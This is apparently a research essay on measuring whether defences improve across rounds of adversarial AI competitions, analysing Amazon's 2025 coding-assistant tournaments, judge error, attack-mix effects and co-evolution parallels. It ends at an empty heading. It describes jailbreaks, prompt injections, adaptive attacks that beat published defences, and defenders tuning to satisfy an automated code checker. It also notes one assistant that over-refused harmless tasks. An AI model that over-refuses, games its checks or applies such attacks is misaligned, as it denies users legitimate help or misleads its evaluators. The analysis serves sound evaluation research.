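# Measuring how defences adapt across successive rounds of an adversarial competition

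## Why a falling attack success rate can mislead

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose, usually at its owner's request, to find out how it fails. Attacks on AI systems built on language models are mostly pieces of text, and the two main kinds are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in an email, a web page or a file, which the model then follows while working on the user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intentions the attack goes against. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for when the user overrides an application's instructions. NIST explains that prompt injection is possible because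 a language model receives its instructions and the data it works on through the same channel, and can mistake one for the other.

Some red teaming is run as a repeated competition. In each round, attackers and defenders compete and the organisers score the result. Either side may then change its system before the next round. Amazon's 2025 coding-assistant tournaments followed this pattern, as did Microsoft's email challenge, whose defences were rebuilt.

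Within a round, an attempt is one try by an attacker against one defended system. The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts, and the defence success rate is one minus that. A judge decides which attempts succeeded. The judge can be a person, a simple program that looks for telltale phrases or, very often, another language model. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), represents the judge as a function that takes the model's response and the attacker's original request and returns true or false. The function does not take the disguised version of the request, because the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted.

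The attack success rate can fall from one round to the next for reasons other than better defences, so a fall alone does not show how much the defences improved. In *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) come close to treating a fall as evidence of improvement. They write that methods for training models to resist attacks kept improving in 2025, and in the same sentence they point to declining success rates for prompt injection. The rates come from AI developers and cover models released between April 2024 and July 2025, each tested shortly after its release. The decline is slight, and attackers with ten tries still got through about half the time. The training methods may well have caused the decline, but the rates cannot show how much of it they caused.

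### What else can move the rate

The defence, attacker effort, test composition and scoring can all change between rounds. Attacker effort means the number, skill, time and motivation of the people or programs attacking, and test composition is the mix of tasks, scenarios and attack types in the attempts. Most readers interpret a falling rate as defender adaptation, which is the change in attack success that changes to the defence cause while attackers, tests and scoring stay the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates can be compared if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each is a valid measurement of its quantity. Ordinary practice can easily violate both conditions.

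An attack success rate depends partly on the attacker's effort, which is easiest to count as the number of tries. Researchers often report the rate as the share of attack goals reached, and they may count a goal as reached if any one of many tries worked. Chouldechova and colleagues analyse a comparison in which one method got a single scored response per goal and its rival got 392. A request with a 1 per cent chance of succeeding on each try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They liken this to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

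Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, show how much the attack success rate can depend on the number of tries. They sent 100 undisguised harmful requests to several models and counted a request as successful if any try within a fixed budget worked. Against Vicuna, an older open model, the rate rose from 58 per cent with 5 tries to 83 per cent with 15, 94 per cent with 36 and 98 per cent with 80, although neither the model nor the requests had changed. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same increase in tries raised the rate only from 7 to 11 per cent. If all the requests had shared the same small chance per try, 80 tries should have raised GPT-4o's rate to nearly 70 per cent, so most requests must have had almost no chance of succeeding however often they were repeated. The effect of the number of tries therefore depends on the system under attack, and no standard correction can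 remove it afterwards. Luo and Han's remedy is to fix the query budget in advance, which holds one part of effort constant. Skill and motivation are harder to measure, and if a contest lost its best attackers after the first round, the success rate would fall even if the defence had not changed.

Scoring errors are a less obvious problem, because they can make equally vulnerable systems appear to differ even when the judge is equally accurate on both. If a judge correctly flags a share T of the real successes and wrongly flags a share F of the failures, the rate it reports will be, on average, T times the true success rate plus F times the true failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems, each with a true success rate of 50 per cent, and a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on both. The reported rates are 46 and 60 per cent. These figures imply that the judge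 catches 76 per cent of real successes on the first system and wrongly flags 16 per cent of failures, against 90 and 30 per cent on the second. The 14-point gap comes entirely from this difference in the judge's errors.

A rebuilt defence may well cause this kind of shift, because it changes how the system phrases its refusals, and there is evidence that judges are sensitive to such changes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites a case in which two judges often mistook one model's way of declining for compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that accuracy varies with the attack, the model and the topic. One widely used judge was right 45 per cent of the time on plain requests to one model and 58 per cent on plain requests to another. The judges are probably more accurate than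 this in everyday use, since the human labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out most of the easy refusals. The experiment also did not vary the defences, so it supports the claim that a judge's errors change when the responses change but does not show how much they change when a defender rebuilds.

### Splitting a fall into mix and rate

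A change in the mix of attacks can lower the overall success rate even when no defence has changed, and the size of this effect can be calculated. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one type of attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. In the first round, half of all attempts are of each type, so the overall rate is 25 per cent. In the second round, 20 per cent are of the first type and 80 per cent of the second, so the overall rate is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 per cent, a drop of more than a third.

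Real success rates differ between types by at least this much. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of instructions hidden in web pages, tests AI agents that browse on a user's behalf. Attacks on Anthropic's Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.57 per cent of the time when the goal was only to corrupt its answer, and 7.90 per cent when the agent had to change something in an application. For the same agent, an even mix of the two types would give an overall rate of about 24 per cent, and a mix of 20 per cent the first type and 80 per cent the second would give about 14 per cent. The labels on test items also affect the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" political requests from one published test set and found that only one would clearly break the provider's policy if the model complied. Organisers who removed items that would not clearly break the policy between rounds would improve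 their test, but would probably also lower the success rate.

Demographers met this problem long ago with death rates, since a town full of old people has a high death rate however healthy the place is. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, give the formula that the demographer Kitagawa published in 1955. Write w for the share of attempts that belong to attack type i, r for the success rate of that type, R for the overall rate, and add a prime for the later round. Then

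$$R' - R = \sum_i (w'_i - w_i)\,\frac{r_i + r'_i}{2} \;+\; \sum_i (r'_i - r_i)\,\frac{w_i + w'_i}{2}$$

The first sum, the mix part, measures how much the overall rate changed because the shares changed. The second, the rate part, measures how much it changed because individual types became more or less successful. In the example, the mix part is (−0.3 × 40) + (0.3 × 10) = −9 points, which is the whole fall, and the rate part is zero.

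If both the mix of attacks and their success rates change, the split between the two effects depends somewhat on a convention. Suppose the first attack type's success rate also drops from 40 to 30 per cent, so that the overall rate falls from 25 to 14 per cent. Kitagawa's formula, which averages the two rounds, assigns 7.5 points of that fall to the mix and 3.5 to the rates. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, multiplies the old rates by the change in mix and the new mix by the change in rates, which gives 9 and 2. The opposite ordering gives 6 and 5. All three splits add up to 11, and none is wrong. Frank argues that the split is pure algebra and has a causal meaning only when someone specifies which what-if comparison they intend and what stays fixed in it.

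The overall rate can even fall when the defence gets worse against both types of attack. If their success rates had risen to 45 and 12 per cent, the shift to a 20/80 mix would still have lowered the overall rate to 18.6 per cent.

Organisers are right to remove the mix part and report the rest when they chose the mix themselves, for instance by assigning tasks. It is less clear that they should when the attackers chose it. If the new defence made the first attack type unrewarding and the attackers drifted to the second, the defence partly caused the shift in mix, and removing the mix part also removes some of the improvement. Keiding and Clayton trace the underlying rule to a 1951 paper by the statistician Simpson, which is that an analyst estimating what a treatment does may hold a cause of the outcome fixed, but not something the treatment itself brought about.

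A given attack type may succeed less often because the defence improved or because the people using it were less skilled, so a fall in its success rate does not by itself show that the defenders adapted.

### The missing cell

To separate those two, we can define s(A,D) as the success rate of one round's attackers, A, against one round's defenders, D, with the same tests and scoring throughout. Two rounds give four pairings of attackers and defenders.

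| | Round-one defenders (D1) | Round-two defenders (D2) |
|---|---|---|
| Round-one attackers (A1) | s(A1,D1), observed | s(A1,D2), usually missing |
| Round-two attackers (A2) | s(A2,D1), usually missing | s(A2,D2), observed |

Most competitions observe only the diagonal. Each round's attackers meet that round's defenders and nobody else, which makes the headline figure a same-round comparison. Now add s(A2,D1) to the difference between the two observed rates and subtract it again:

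s(A2,D2) − s(A1,D1) = [s(A2,D2) − s(A2,D1)] + [s(A2,D1) − s(A1,D1)]

The first bracket compares new and old defenders against the same attackers, so it is defender adaptation. The second compares new and old attackers against the same defenders, so it is the change in the attackers. The identity holds for any value of s(A2,D1) whatever, and for that reason it cannot supply the value. Suppose attacks succeeded 40 per cent of the time in round one and 20 per cent in round two. Everything then hangs on a number that nobody measured:

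| If s(A2,D1) had been | Change from the defenders | Change from the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −40 points | +20 points |
| 40% | −20 points | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | −20 points |
| 10% | +10 points | −30 points |

In the top row, the defenders made large gains against stronger attackers, and the fall in the success rate understates those gains. In the bottom row, the defenders made their system worse, but the success rate still fell because the attackers were weaker. A reported fall from 40 to 20 per cent is consistent with every row. Similarly, a flat success rate does not show that the defences stayed the same.

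The other missing cell offers a second route. Going through s(A1,D2) gives [s(A1,D2) − s(A1,D1)] for the defenders and [s(A2,D2) − s(A1,D2)] for the attackers, and there is no reason why the two routes should agree. If the defenders studied the round-one attacks and built against them, D2 might stop nearly everything A1 can do, say all but 5 per cent. That route credits the defence with 35 points. Against the round-two attackers the gain might be 20. Both figures would be correct, for different attackers. (If the tests and the scoring changed too, there are sixteen possible combinations, of which the competition observed two.)

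Organisers who kept their records can sometimes fill a cell afterwards by cross-round replay, which means running attacks from one round against defences from another. A frozen reference is an attacker, defender or attack set that stays unchanged across rounds, so that the other side can be measured against something constant. However, a recorded attack cannot adapt to a new defence as the attacker who wrote it could. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes three attackers: one who does not know the defence and uses a fixed page, one who can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and revise the attack, and one who reuses pages tuned against another agent. Replay resembles the third case.

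Given time with the unfamiliar defence, the attackers would presumably do at least as well as their old recordings. Replaying round-one attacks against D2 therefore probably gives too low a figure for s(A1,D2) and makes the new defence look better than it is. Replaying round-two attacks against D1 errs in the opposite direction, because too low a figure for s(A2,D1) makes the new defence's gain over the old one look too small. An evaluator who can do both gets something like a range for that gain.

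### From fewer successes to more robustness

The usual argument can now be set out in full. It has more steps than people generally state.

1. A smaller share of attempts succeeded in the later round, by more than chance would explain.
2. The scoring was the same in both rounds: the same unit, the same number of tries per goal, and a judge with the same errors.
3. The test composition was the same, or its change does not account for the fall.
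4. The later attackers were at least as strong as the earlier ones, so that s(A2,D1) is no lower than s(A1,D1).
5. Therefore the changes to the defence reduced the success of the attackers it met.
6. What stopped those attackers would also stop attacks unlike theirs, including attacks that someone designs for this particular defence.
7. Therefore the system is more robust.

Step 5 follows from steps 1 to 4. If the later attackers were at least as strong as the earlier ones, the observed fall is also a minimum for what the defenders achieved. Growing prize money or returning entrants may make a decent case for step 4, even if nobody measured the missing cell. But that case depends on who took part and how hard they worked, and the success rate is not evidence for it.

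The move from step 5 to step 7 needs a different kind of evidence. Specific resistance is resistance to attacks that resemble those the defender has already seen. General robustness also covers attacks unlike any the defender has seen, including those an adaptive attacker designs or revises for the defence at hand. Repeated competition is very good at producing specific resistance, because defenders get new attacks to study each round. Whether it also produces general robustness depends on how much the next round's attacks differ from those.

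The record of published defences is a reason to doubt step 6. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that claims for several defences were based on tests against only some of the known attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

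*BrowseSafe++* reports newer figures from seven browsing agents and 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on between 0.49 and 4.00 per cent of tasks. When the attacker could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, they succeeded on between 30.66 and 95.41 per cent. Some of that increase could come from having 64 attempts instead of one, and the published rates allow a rough check. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 started at 0.49 per cent. Assuming each attempt is independent, repeating unchanged attacks 64 times at that average rate would succeed on at most about 27 per cent of tasks. The revised attacks succeeded on 65 per cent, so most of the increase must be due to revision. For Sonnet 5, which went from 2.05 to 30.66 per cent, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 73 per cent, so repetition alone could in principle account for the whole increase.

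None of this rules out general robustness. The International AI Safety Report (2026) says that developers have made models harder to subvert, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. In a competition, the evidence for step 6 has to come from attackers who knew what defence they faced, had time to work on it, and were free to try attacks the defenders had not prepared for.

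## Amazon's coding-assistant tournaments of 2025

In the first half of 2025, ten university teams took part in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, five as attackers and five as defenders. The defenders built coding assistants, and the attackers built programs that conversed with those assistants and tried to draw out Python code with security flaws, code for a cyberattack, or a detailed explanation of how to carry one out. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' own account, gives the results of three tournaments in enough detail for a reader to recompute them.

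In each tournament every attacker met every defender, making 25 match-ups. Each match-up had 200 conversations of at most five prompts and five replies, for a total of 5,000 conversations per tournament. Each conversation counts here as one attempt. After each tournament, Amazon returned labelled conversations to the teams, who rebuilt their systems for the next one. The rules forbade changes during a tournament. Four teams from each side went on to a final, in which human experts also attacked the assistants by hand.

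The rules on models and response times stayed fixed. All five defenders had to build on the same 8-billion-parameter model, which Amazon made for the competition so that attackers couldn't download and study it. Defenders could add small models to check prompts and replies, up to 800 million parameters in total. Attackers could run any open model, but neither side could call a commercial model during a match, and every reply had to arrive within 45 seconds. These limits rule out some explanations for a change in the success rate, such as a defender switching to a much larger model.

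### How Amazon scored a conversation

Amazon CodeGuru, an automatic code checker, first scanned any Python in the assistant's replies. If it found a flaw of medium severity or worse, the attacker won the conversation. If it found nothing, three human annotators with cybersecurity experience read the conversation and decided by majority whether the assistant had helped with something malicious. Reading code is slow, so the annotators mostly judged the request. If the request was malicious and the assistant answered with any code, the attacker won, even if that code could do no harm.

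Goyal, Sahai and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Adversarial Arena*, a later analysis by the same organisers, that checkers of this kind produce false alarms. Many of the flaws are also ordinary. The most common in the third tournament was the resource leak, where a program fails to release something it has opened, such as a file. An assistant can write code like that without being manipulated. Some defenders also trained with the checker. Carnegie Mellon's team used CodeGuru as part of the reward when training the component that repaired flawed code, so some of any improvement may come from satisfying CodeGuru rather than from writing safer programs.

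The human labels are noisier. All three annotators agreed on 73 per cent of the 3,900 conversations for which Goyal and colleagues report agreement figures, but most conversations were plainly harmless, and annotators would often agree on those by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The published value is 0.385. The vote counts imply that two annotators picked at random agreed 82 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent expected by chance. The attacker won 593 of the 3,900 conversations, 369 of them on a two-to-one vote.

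The organisers also revised the annotators' guidelines five times, partly in response to what they learned during the competition. The revisions were sensible, but they may have made the scoring of malicious assistance stricter or more lenient between tournaments, and nobody has measured which.

### The ranking formulas

An attacker could have raised its success rate by repeating one good attack, and a defender could have achieved a perfect record by refusing everything. Amazon adjusted both scores to prevent this. For an attacker in a single match-up,

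$$\text{adjusted attack success} = \text{attack success rate} \times \frac{\text{diversity}}{100}$$

and the attacker's overall score is the average over the five defenders. Diversity depends on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, averaged over all pairs of successful conversations. A diversity near 100 means little overlap. Most scores were above 90, so the adjustment usually took off only a few per cent. The largest exception came in the third tournament, when one attacker succeeded in 19 per cent of its conversations with a defender but had a diversity of only 60, which cut its score to 11.4. BLEU looks at wording, so an attacker who kept paraphrasing one idea could still score well. The organisers accepted this, since they wanted to encourage paraphrase.

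For a defender,

$$\text{adjusted defence success} = \text{mean defence success rate} \times \left(\frac{\text{utility}}{100}\right)^4$$

Utility measures how well the assistant performs on several sets of harmless tasks relative to the original 8-billion-parameter model. Amazon capped each result at 100, so that nobody could gain by improving the model's general ability, and then averaged them. The win rate is multiplied by the fourth power of utility, so an assistant with 90 per cent utility keeps only 66 per cent of its score. In the first tournament one assistant won 87.1 per cent of its conversations, but its utility of 74.7 reduced its adjusted score to 27.1. It ranked below an assistant that had won 50.3 per cent with its utility intact.

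### The trend, recomputed

Apart from the best attacker's score, the figures below are computed from the organisers' tables by adding up or averaging the published results.

| | First tournament | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attack success rate | 31.2% | 32.7% | 26.8% |
| The same, without conversations in which either system broke down | 31.9% | 32.4% | 25.1% |
| Successes through vulnerable code | 967 | 1,378 | 1,039 |
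| Successes through malicious assistance | 587 | 237 | 178 |
| Successes through a breakdown of the assistant | 6 | 22 | 121 |
| Best attacker's adjusted score | 42.3 | 36.4 | 55.9 |
| Mean adjusted score of the other four attackers | 26.9 | 29.8 | 17.4 |
| Mean utility of the defenders | 89.8 | 97.1 | 98.4 |
| Mean adjusted defence score | 48.1 | 59.9 | 69.4 |

The plain attack success rate rose by 1.5 points between the first and second tournaments, then fell by 6 points in the third. The rise could easily be chance with five teams a side, but it does not support the statement by Sahai and colleagues that the defenders' models became "consistently safer with each tournament". The highest defence success rate fell from 90.1 per cent in the first tournament to 86.6 in the second and 85.4 in the third, while the lowest rose from 41.4 to 41.7 to 49.2.

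The adjusted defence score rose from each tournament to the next, which is the best support for the organisers' statement. However, most of the rise came from assistants regaining utility. If every assistant had kept full utility throughout, the adjusted score would have equalled the plain defence rate, which went from 68.8 to 67.3 to 73.2 per cent. The recovery is still an achievement, because the defenders made their assistants useful again without making them much easier to attack. Over-refusal probably did not lower the first tournament's overall attack success rate by much, although the assistant with 74.7 per cent utility looks like it refused too often. Attackers succeeded 29.8 per cent of the time against the two assistants that had kept full utility, close to the average for all five.

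The published defence rates add up only if Amazon counted a conversation in which the assistant broke down as a success for the attacker. Assistants broke down 121 times in the third tournament, and a single assistant accounted for 119 of these breakdowns. Five attackers met with 59, 27, 24, 5 and 4 of the 119, which suggests that something in certain attackers' prompts triggered the fault, though not that anyone intended it. The attacker with 59 has a published success rate of 36 per cent against that assistant, but only 6.5 per cent of their conversations produced anything harmful. Without the breakdowns, that attacker would have finished fourth instead of third. When an attacking program broke down, the defender got the point. This happened 128 times in the first tournament, once in the second and 27 times in the third. If both kinds of breakdown are excluded, the attackers' success rate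 fell by about 7 points from the first tournament to the third, instead of 4.

### Malicious assistance and vulnerable code

Successes through malicious assistance fell by 70 per cent over the three tournaments. Successes through vulnerable code rose by more than 40 per cent in the second tournament and ended slightly above where they had started. So "consistently safer" fits only the counts for malicious assistance.

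The order of scoring explains little of the fall in malicious assistance. Annotators never saw conversations that the code checker had already flagged, so any malicious help in them went uncounted, and a rise in flawed code would have hidden more of it. But among the conversations in which the checker found no flaw, the share with malicious assistance still fell, from 14.6 per cent in the first tournament to 6.5 in the second and 4.5 in the third. The checker also flagged about as many conversations in the third tournament as in the first, and hidden cases could account for the difference between the two only if the third had about 400 more of them.

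A change in the attackers' goals is harder to dismiss. Goyal and colleagues report that most attackers found vulnerable code easier to elicit and came to concentrate on it. The number of successful malicious requests may therefore have fallen because the assistants refused more of them or because they received fewer. The published tables break down successes by kind but not attempts, so readers cannot calculate a success rate for malicious requests. An appendix to *Adversarial Arena* nonetheless treats the falling count as a sign that the defenders had adapted.

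The timing gives some reason to think that attackers switched from seeking malicious assistance to seeking vulnerable code. Between the first and second tournaments, malicious-assistance successes fell by 350 and vulnerable-code successes rose by 411, so the total hardly changed. In the third tournament both fell. If better refusals prompted a switch, the defenders would deserve part of the credit. Sahai and colleagues also report, from reading the conversations, that simple attacks which had worked in the first tournament seldom worked in the second. This observation concerns the defences directly, though it is an impression rather than a count. Anyone with the full set of conversations could investigate further by counting the malicious requests in each tournament.

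Goyal and colleagues suggest discouraging such lopsided attacking by scoring attackers on the harmonic mean of their success rates for the different kinds of harm, which stays close to the lowest rate. The best attacker of the third tournament obtained vulnerable code in 52.9 per cent of its conversations and malicious assistance in 3.1 per cent, for a harmonic mean of 5.9. An attacker with the same total split evenly between the two would have scored 28.

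### One attacker against the rest

The average for the third tournament conceals a split among the attackers. The best one succeeded in 58.7 per cent of its conversations, before any adjustment for diversity, and the other four averaged 18.8 per cent. In the second tournament the corresponding figures were 37.7 and 31.5. The gap appears against every defender:

| Defender, by rank in the third tournament | Best attacker's success rate | Mean of the other four attackers |
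|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.5% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 65.5% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 38.5% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 61.5% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 83.5% | 42.6% |

(The figures for the third defender include its breakdowns. Without counting those as successes they would be 25 and 10 per cent.)

The second-ranked defender won 95 per cent of its conversations with four of the attackers and about a third of its conversations with the fifth. Without the fifth attacker, the tournament's attack success rate would have been 18.8 per cent, and the defenders would seem to have made enormous progress. If two or three attackers like it had entered, the rate would have gone up instead of down. With so few attackers, the average depends heavily on which ones enter.

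This pattern would fit defenders that had acquired specific resistance, since they did well against most of the attackers and badly against one that had presumably found something new. The organisers also said that the models grew resistant to attacks similar to those of earlier tournaments, which is consistent with specific resistance and should not be read as a claim of general robustness. Another possible explanation is that the other four attackers had become worse, for instance because a new version of a program worked less well than the old one.

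Readers cannot decide between these from the published tables, which list teams by rank under labels that the organisers reassigned for every tournament. The best attacker of the third tournament may have come first or last in January. The organisers report large swings in the rankings, particularly among attackers. Amazon must know which team was which and could trace each one through the competition, but outside readers can follow only the averages of the whole field. Amazon has also published no match-ups between one tournament's attackers and another's defenders, so the two missing cells of the two-by-two table stay empty.

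### What changed between the tournaments

After the first tournament, attackers complained that they could not learn enough about each defender from 200 conversations. From the second tournament on, Amazon added a probing phase of 200 unscored conversations per match-up before the scored ones. Teams could not retrain their programs or change them by hand between probing and scoring, but a program that adapted by itself could use what it had learned. The labels were shuffled in this phase too, so attackers could find out how an assistant behaved but did not know whose it was.

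The second tournament's attackers had a probing phase, which the first tournament's attackers lacked, so a roughly unchanged success rate could well hide an improvement in the defences. The second and third tournaments are easier to compare because both had a probing phase, though attackers may have become better at exploiting it. Several teams built planners that chose each attack based on the results of earlier ones.

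The utility tests changed as well. Besides coding problems and harmless questions about security, the organisers added tasks closer to real programming, such as sending requests to a server, and conversations that opened with a malicious request and ended with a harmless one. After the second tournament, they began to disguise harmless coding problems with simple jailbreak techniques taken from the attackers. The mean utility scores of 89.8 in the first tournament and 98.4 in the third therefore come from different tests. The later tests look harder, so the scores may understate the defenders' recovery, although the teams did receive sample problems for practice.

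Harder utility tests can also raise the attack success rate. If a defender loses points for refusing harmless requests that look like attacks, it has to answer more suspicious requests, and some of those will be real attacks. This would make the fall in attack success in the third tournament more impressive. The organisers struggled to keep the tests up to date as attack strategies multiplied, and they recommend that future competitions make attackers responsible for some of the utility testing.

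Finally, defenders could train on the attacks that had beaten them. Carnegie Mellon's and Virginia Tech's teams built training data from earlier tournaments. Attackers used the same material, and the University of Texas at Dallas trained a stand-in defender on it to practise against. Sahai and colleagues think this explains the swings in the rankings. An attacker who does well leaves behind many labelled examples of its methods, and a defender who does badly collects more examples than its rivals. In the first tournament, the weakest assistant produced something harmful in 582 conversations and the strongest in 99, so the weakest had nearly six times as many examples to learn from.

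If that account is right, the teams' defence success rates should have converged, and they did. The gap between the best and worst rates was 48.7 points in the first tournament, 44.9 in the second and 36.2 in the third. This is only weak support, because extreme results tend to move towards the average anyway.

### The incentive to hold back good attacks

The 2025 rules gave attackers a reason to withhold their best methods before the final. Amazon awarded prizes by rank in the final, with $250,000 for first place and $100,000 for second on each side. No team was eliminated during the three earlier tournaments, but a team had to meet a minimum standard by the end of the third to reach the final, and the earlier results could break a tie. An attacker that used its best attack in January would have revealed it to all five defenders, given them months to train against it, and won no money for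 doing so.

Sahai et al. and Goyal et al. both recognise this incentive, but neither paper gives an example of a team acting on it. Teams also had reason not to, because scored tournaments were how they got expert labels on their attacks against real opponents. Practice runs supplied many conversations (the total, including tournaments, was more than 96,000), but Amazon labelled only those from the official tournaments. Some attackers built their own defender to test against, which made them less dependent on the tournaments.

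Withholding attacks would lower the success rate of any tournament in which it occurred and make the defences look better than they were. Its effect on the trend depends on when the attackers stopped withholding. If they saved attacks during the first two tournaments and used them in the third, the published figures understate the defenders' progress. If they waited for the final, withholding explains part of the fall in the third tournament's success rate. The best attacker's rise from 36.4 to 55.9 could come from attacks saved earlier, but it could just as well come from better engineering. The final's success rates might help to settle this, but the published counts stop at the third tournament.

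Sahai and colleagues propose holding tournaments more often, or continuously, and ranking teams by a weighted average of their results across several. Teams would then get some credit for an attack whenever they used it. Averaging would also reduce the swings caused by defenders training on the latest winner.

### The 19,683 conversations

*Adversarial Arena* treats the competition mainly as a way to produce training data. The three tournaments and the final yielded about 20,000 labelled conversations, and Goyal and colleagues kept 19,683 after removing the incomplete ones. The three tournaments produced 15,000 of the total, so the final must have supplied roughly 5,000.

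The paper measures how much conversations differed between tournaments. A small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, converts each conversation into a vector. The distance between two conversations is one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction. If the tournaments had all produced similar conversations, two conversations from different tournaments would on average be no further apart than two from the same tournament.

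| Conversations grouped by | Mean distance within a group | Mean distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 0.290 | 0.321 |
| Defender | 0.311 | 0.328 |
| Tournament | 0.302 | 0.327 |

Conversations from different tournaments were about 8 per cent further apart than conversations from the same one. The content therefore changed between rounds, though a change of attacker made a slightly larger difference. The attacks had probably changed, but each conversation includes the assistant's replies, so a new style of refusal would also increase the distance. The measure also does not capture whether the later attacks were harder to resist.

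Goyal and colleagues then examined whether the data could make a different model safer. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 9,942 conversations without vulnerable code and tested it on CyberSecEval, a public benchmark that none of the competitors had written. The share of secure code rose from 72.6 to 86.0 per cent. Training on 13,336 conversations without malicious assistance raised the share of requests for help with cyberattacks that the model refused from 57.1 to 73.9 per cent.

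This experiment uses a fixed set of attacks as a reference, which the tournaments never had, and the gain extends to prompts from outside the competition. That is some evidence that defenders could learn more from the conversations than how to block particular opponents. The evidence is limited because the benchmark's prompts do not adapt to the model, and a higher refusal rate means less if the model also refuses more harmless requests. The experiment also pools all the tournaments and uses a model that never competed, so it does not measure how much the competing assistants improved between tournaments.

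### The second year

Amazon held the competition again in 2026 with a different task. The *Call for Proposals* (2025) kept the format of five teams against five, but asked the defenders to build agents that add features and fixes to entire web applications. Each tournament has two phases. In the first, simulated users give the agents programming tasks. In the second, the attackers' programs look for weaknesses in the finished applications and try to exploit them. Automated tests and human evaluation together determine the score.

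Several of the changes address problems from 2025. Attackers now have to supply harmless simulated users, which gives them a share of the utility testing, as Sahai and colleagues had recommended. Defenders supply the malicious ones, which they use against one another's assistants. An exploit that works on a running application is better evidence of a flaw than a checker's warning. There are also more tournaments. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* lists six rounds from March to August and a final in September. But the prizes still depend on the final, and the earlier rounds still break ties, so attackers have the same reason as before to hold back.

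The ten teams named by Amazon (2026) include both winners from the first year, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign for the defenders and Purdue University for the attackers (Amazon, *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*, 2025). Teams can customise Amazon's own Nova models, which replace the purpose-built model of 2025. Amazon planned to announce the new winners in October 2026, but it does not appear to have published winners or success rates by early December. Any rates it does publish will not extend the 2025 trend, because the task, the underlying models and the scoring have all changed.

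## Evolving robots tested against past and future opponents

Researchers who evolve robots met this measurement problem in the 1990s, and unlike most competition organisers they could run the missing pairings. They start with a population of controllers, the programs that steer the robots, with random settings. They score every controller, copy the best ones with small random changes, and repeat. Each repetition is a generation. In competitive co-evolution, they evolve two populations at once and score each against the other. In the usual example, predator robots have to catch prey robots, which have to avoid capture. A generation corresponds roughly to a round, with the predators as attackers and the prey as defenders.

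The researchers hoped for an arms race, in which every advance on one side would force an advance on the other, but they could not tell from the scores whether they had one. If predators and prey improve at the same pace, the share of prey caught stays level, just as it would if neither side improved. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in place. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of such scores over time "effectively meaningless", because the opponents change from point to point.

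The two sides can also cycle through the same strategies. Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of rock–paper–scissors players, and selection always favoured the players who did best against their current opponents. When one population came to prefer rock, the other moved towards paper, and the first then moved towards scissors. After about 40 generations, both were back where they had started.

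Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, found a similar loop in simulated robots. Their predators had a camera, while their prey could move twice as fast but sensed only what was within a few centimetres. Predators that chased did well against prey that stood still by a wall. Prey that kept moving outran the chasers, but predators that waited in one place could catch them as they passed. The prey's safest response to a waiting predator was to stand still again. In the most successful run, the prey took up fast movement in generation 21, dropped it 15 generations later, and returned to it in generations 58 and 98.

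### Local, historical and global progress

An invented contest shows how such a loop would look to the organisers. It has three possible defences and three possible attacks. Before each round, the defenders switch to the best defence against the attacks they last saw, and the attackers then find the best attack on the new defence. The table extends the earlier two-by-two table to four rounds and gives the attack success rate for every pairing.

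| | Round-one defence | Round-two defence | Round-three defence | Round-four defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-one attacks | 60% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Round-two attacks | 40% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Round-three attacks | 20% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Round-four attacks | 60% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The same-round success rate, on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, stays at 60 per cent, and the round-four defence is the same as the round-one defence. Organisers who replayed only the previous round's attacks would miss this repetition and report three improvements in a row, because each new defence cuts the success rate of those attacks from 60 to 20 per cent.

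Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, blames much of the confusion about co-evolution on people lumping together three notions of progress. Local progress is better performance against current opponents, historical progress against previous opponents, and global progress against all possible opponents. The invented defenders make local progress at every rebuild. They make no lasting historical progress, and no global progress either, since each defence lets through an average of 40 per cent across the three attacks. For an AI system, global progress would be close to a gain in general robustness. Nobody can test against every possible opponent, so researchers have to estimate global progress from a sample, and the estimate depends heavily on which opponents they choose.

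### Opponents from the same run

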